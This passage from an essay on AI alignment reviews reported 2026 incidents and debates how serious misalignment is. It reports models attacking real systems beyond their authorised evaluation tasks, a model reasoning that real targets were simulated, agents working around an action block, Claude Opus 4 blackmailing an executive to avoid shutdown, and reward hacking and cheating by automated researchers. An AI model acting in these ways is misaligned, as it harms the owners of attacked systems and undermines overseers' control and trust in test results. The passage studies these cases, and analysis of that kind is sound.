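Models have also gone beyond what they were authorised to do outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Claude models had also gained access to real organisations' systems in evaluations commissioned by Anthropic.

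Anthropic later published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, the model was assigned a simulated break-in and told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it changed its view after looking more closely. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When it edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

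Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. If that is right, the model was pursuing what its users had asked for with too little regard for anything else, rather than a strange goal that training had planted unnoticed. The biased reasoning looks more like a habit of thought, and it is worrying because it could get round a rule that the model would otherwise follow. The models also differed. One stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when given hints that it did not.

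Some evidence also suggests that a flawed objective may have contributed. ITmedia's *Anthropic Strengthens Safety Measures After Claude "Deviations"* (2026), a Japanese trade report, says that Anthropic undid three days of one model's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to review them, and found cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 percent of them. Hacker-Opus joined in every simulated version of the recent attacks, and its untrained predecessor did not, which led Qi and colleagues to call reward hacking a plausible contributor to the incidents. But Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and did not find one. The habit did not become more common during training, although one would expect it to if the environments had rewarded it directly.

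The incidents bear mostly on claim 4. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret because the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

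The frequency of such behaviour remains uncertain. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. That is encouraging, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar, so dividing four by 481 million does not give a meaningful rate. Anthropic also judged the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but it was assessing its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

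Writers who expect the worst from AI have collected cases of bad behavior from several companies. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions agents that tried other commands to get around a block the Chinese Qwen team had placed on certain actions. By the obstacle test, this is goal-seeking rather than habit. But the agents were seeking success at the task, and one cannot tell from a list of bad cases how many other agents respected the block.

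### Faults that developers repaired

Anthropic says it has removed the best-known AI misbehaviour of 2025, blackmail by Claude Opus 4. In a test at a fictional company, the model read emails revealing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that the model resorted to tactics such as blackmail in up to 96 percent of the relevant scenarios. Anthropic first suspected the later stages of training, in which people's ratings shape the model. It now thinks the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and that later training had failed to suppress it.

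If so, the model had picked up a motive from stories, and neither a flawed reward nor a misread one was to blame. In 2001 Yudkowsky had complained that science fiction gave machines human motives they had no reason to have. A machine can apparently acquire something like those motives by being trained on science fiction. This doesn't resemble natural selection at all, and someone who reasoned only from selection would have missed it.

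Anthropic reported that examples of good behaviour were not enough to fix the problem, and that teaching the model why the bad behaviour was wrong worked best. This suggests that a model can apply a reason in situations the examples did not cover, as optimists about emergent misalignment had hoped. But Anthropic sells the model it was assessing, and a newer model might also have learned to recognise a famous test.

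AI systems now do some of the work of fixing alignment failures. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports the main result of an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which automated researchers fixed all ten failures they were given and tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes an experiment from that spring. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 beat human researchers at an alignment task by a wide margin, recovering 97 percent of a gap in performance, but they also found ways to hack the reward.

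These results favour MacAskill's expectation that developers will use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. They are direct evidence against the idea that any gap between training and behaviour must be hard to fix. They are weaker evidence about claim 4, because somebody had already identified the ten failures, whereas Mythos 5 failed in a way that nobody had thought to test. Also, if an AI researcher occasionally cheats, its work has to be checked by someone who doesn't.

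### Odd motives and dangerous ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI system to be disastrous if training leaves it with strange motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that a mind pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would probably be disastrous, but he denies that developers need to build such a mind.

Carlsmith thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions safely. This depends mostly on whether the AI turns down opportunities to deceive people or seize power, not on which distant future it would prefer. A person can refuse to steal from a shopkeeper without sharing the shopkeeper's hopes for the year 3000. Carlsmith also thinks an AI's refusals might work in strange, non-human ways and still be adequate in the situations that actually arise. Image classifiers, similarly, make mistakes on doctored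 pictures that would never fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training.

He also doubts that current systems are as alien as the argument assumes. Like Pope, he points out that they learn concepts such as honesty early in training. When models have misbehaved, he writes, it has mostly been for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value their developers had given them. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a really bizarre goal. The 2026 incidents, on Anthropic's account, also happened for reasons people can understand.

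Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count the evidence on one side only. They treat a chatbot's strange outburst as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat the rarity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easy. The complaint is fair, provided that one weighs each case by how likely it would be if alignment were hard and if it were easy. Good behaviour in an ordinary conversation is likely either way, so it is weak evidence. Good behaviour from a capable system with an unsupervised chance to gain power would be much stronger evidence, but there are far fewer examples of it.

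Carlsmith lists several weaknesses in his own argument. An AI with long-term goals might find the nearest harmful action that its refusals don't cover. It might fake good behaviour, and strange motives would make it harder to predict how a refusal will apply in a new situation. Developers may also have to get this right the first time that a failure would be catastrophic. Mythos 5 suggests a further difficulty. A model's refusal to attack real systems protects nobody if the model can persuade itself that the systems are simulated, and it can do that without an alien goal. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such refusals could hold in AI systems smarter than people. He still calls relying on them "extremely dangerous", and thinks that if people have to do so with early generations of AI, they should move quickly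 to a safer arrangement.
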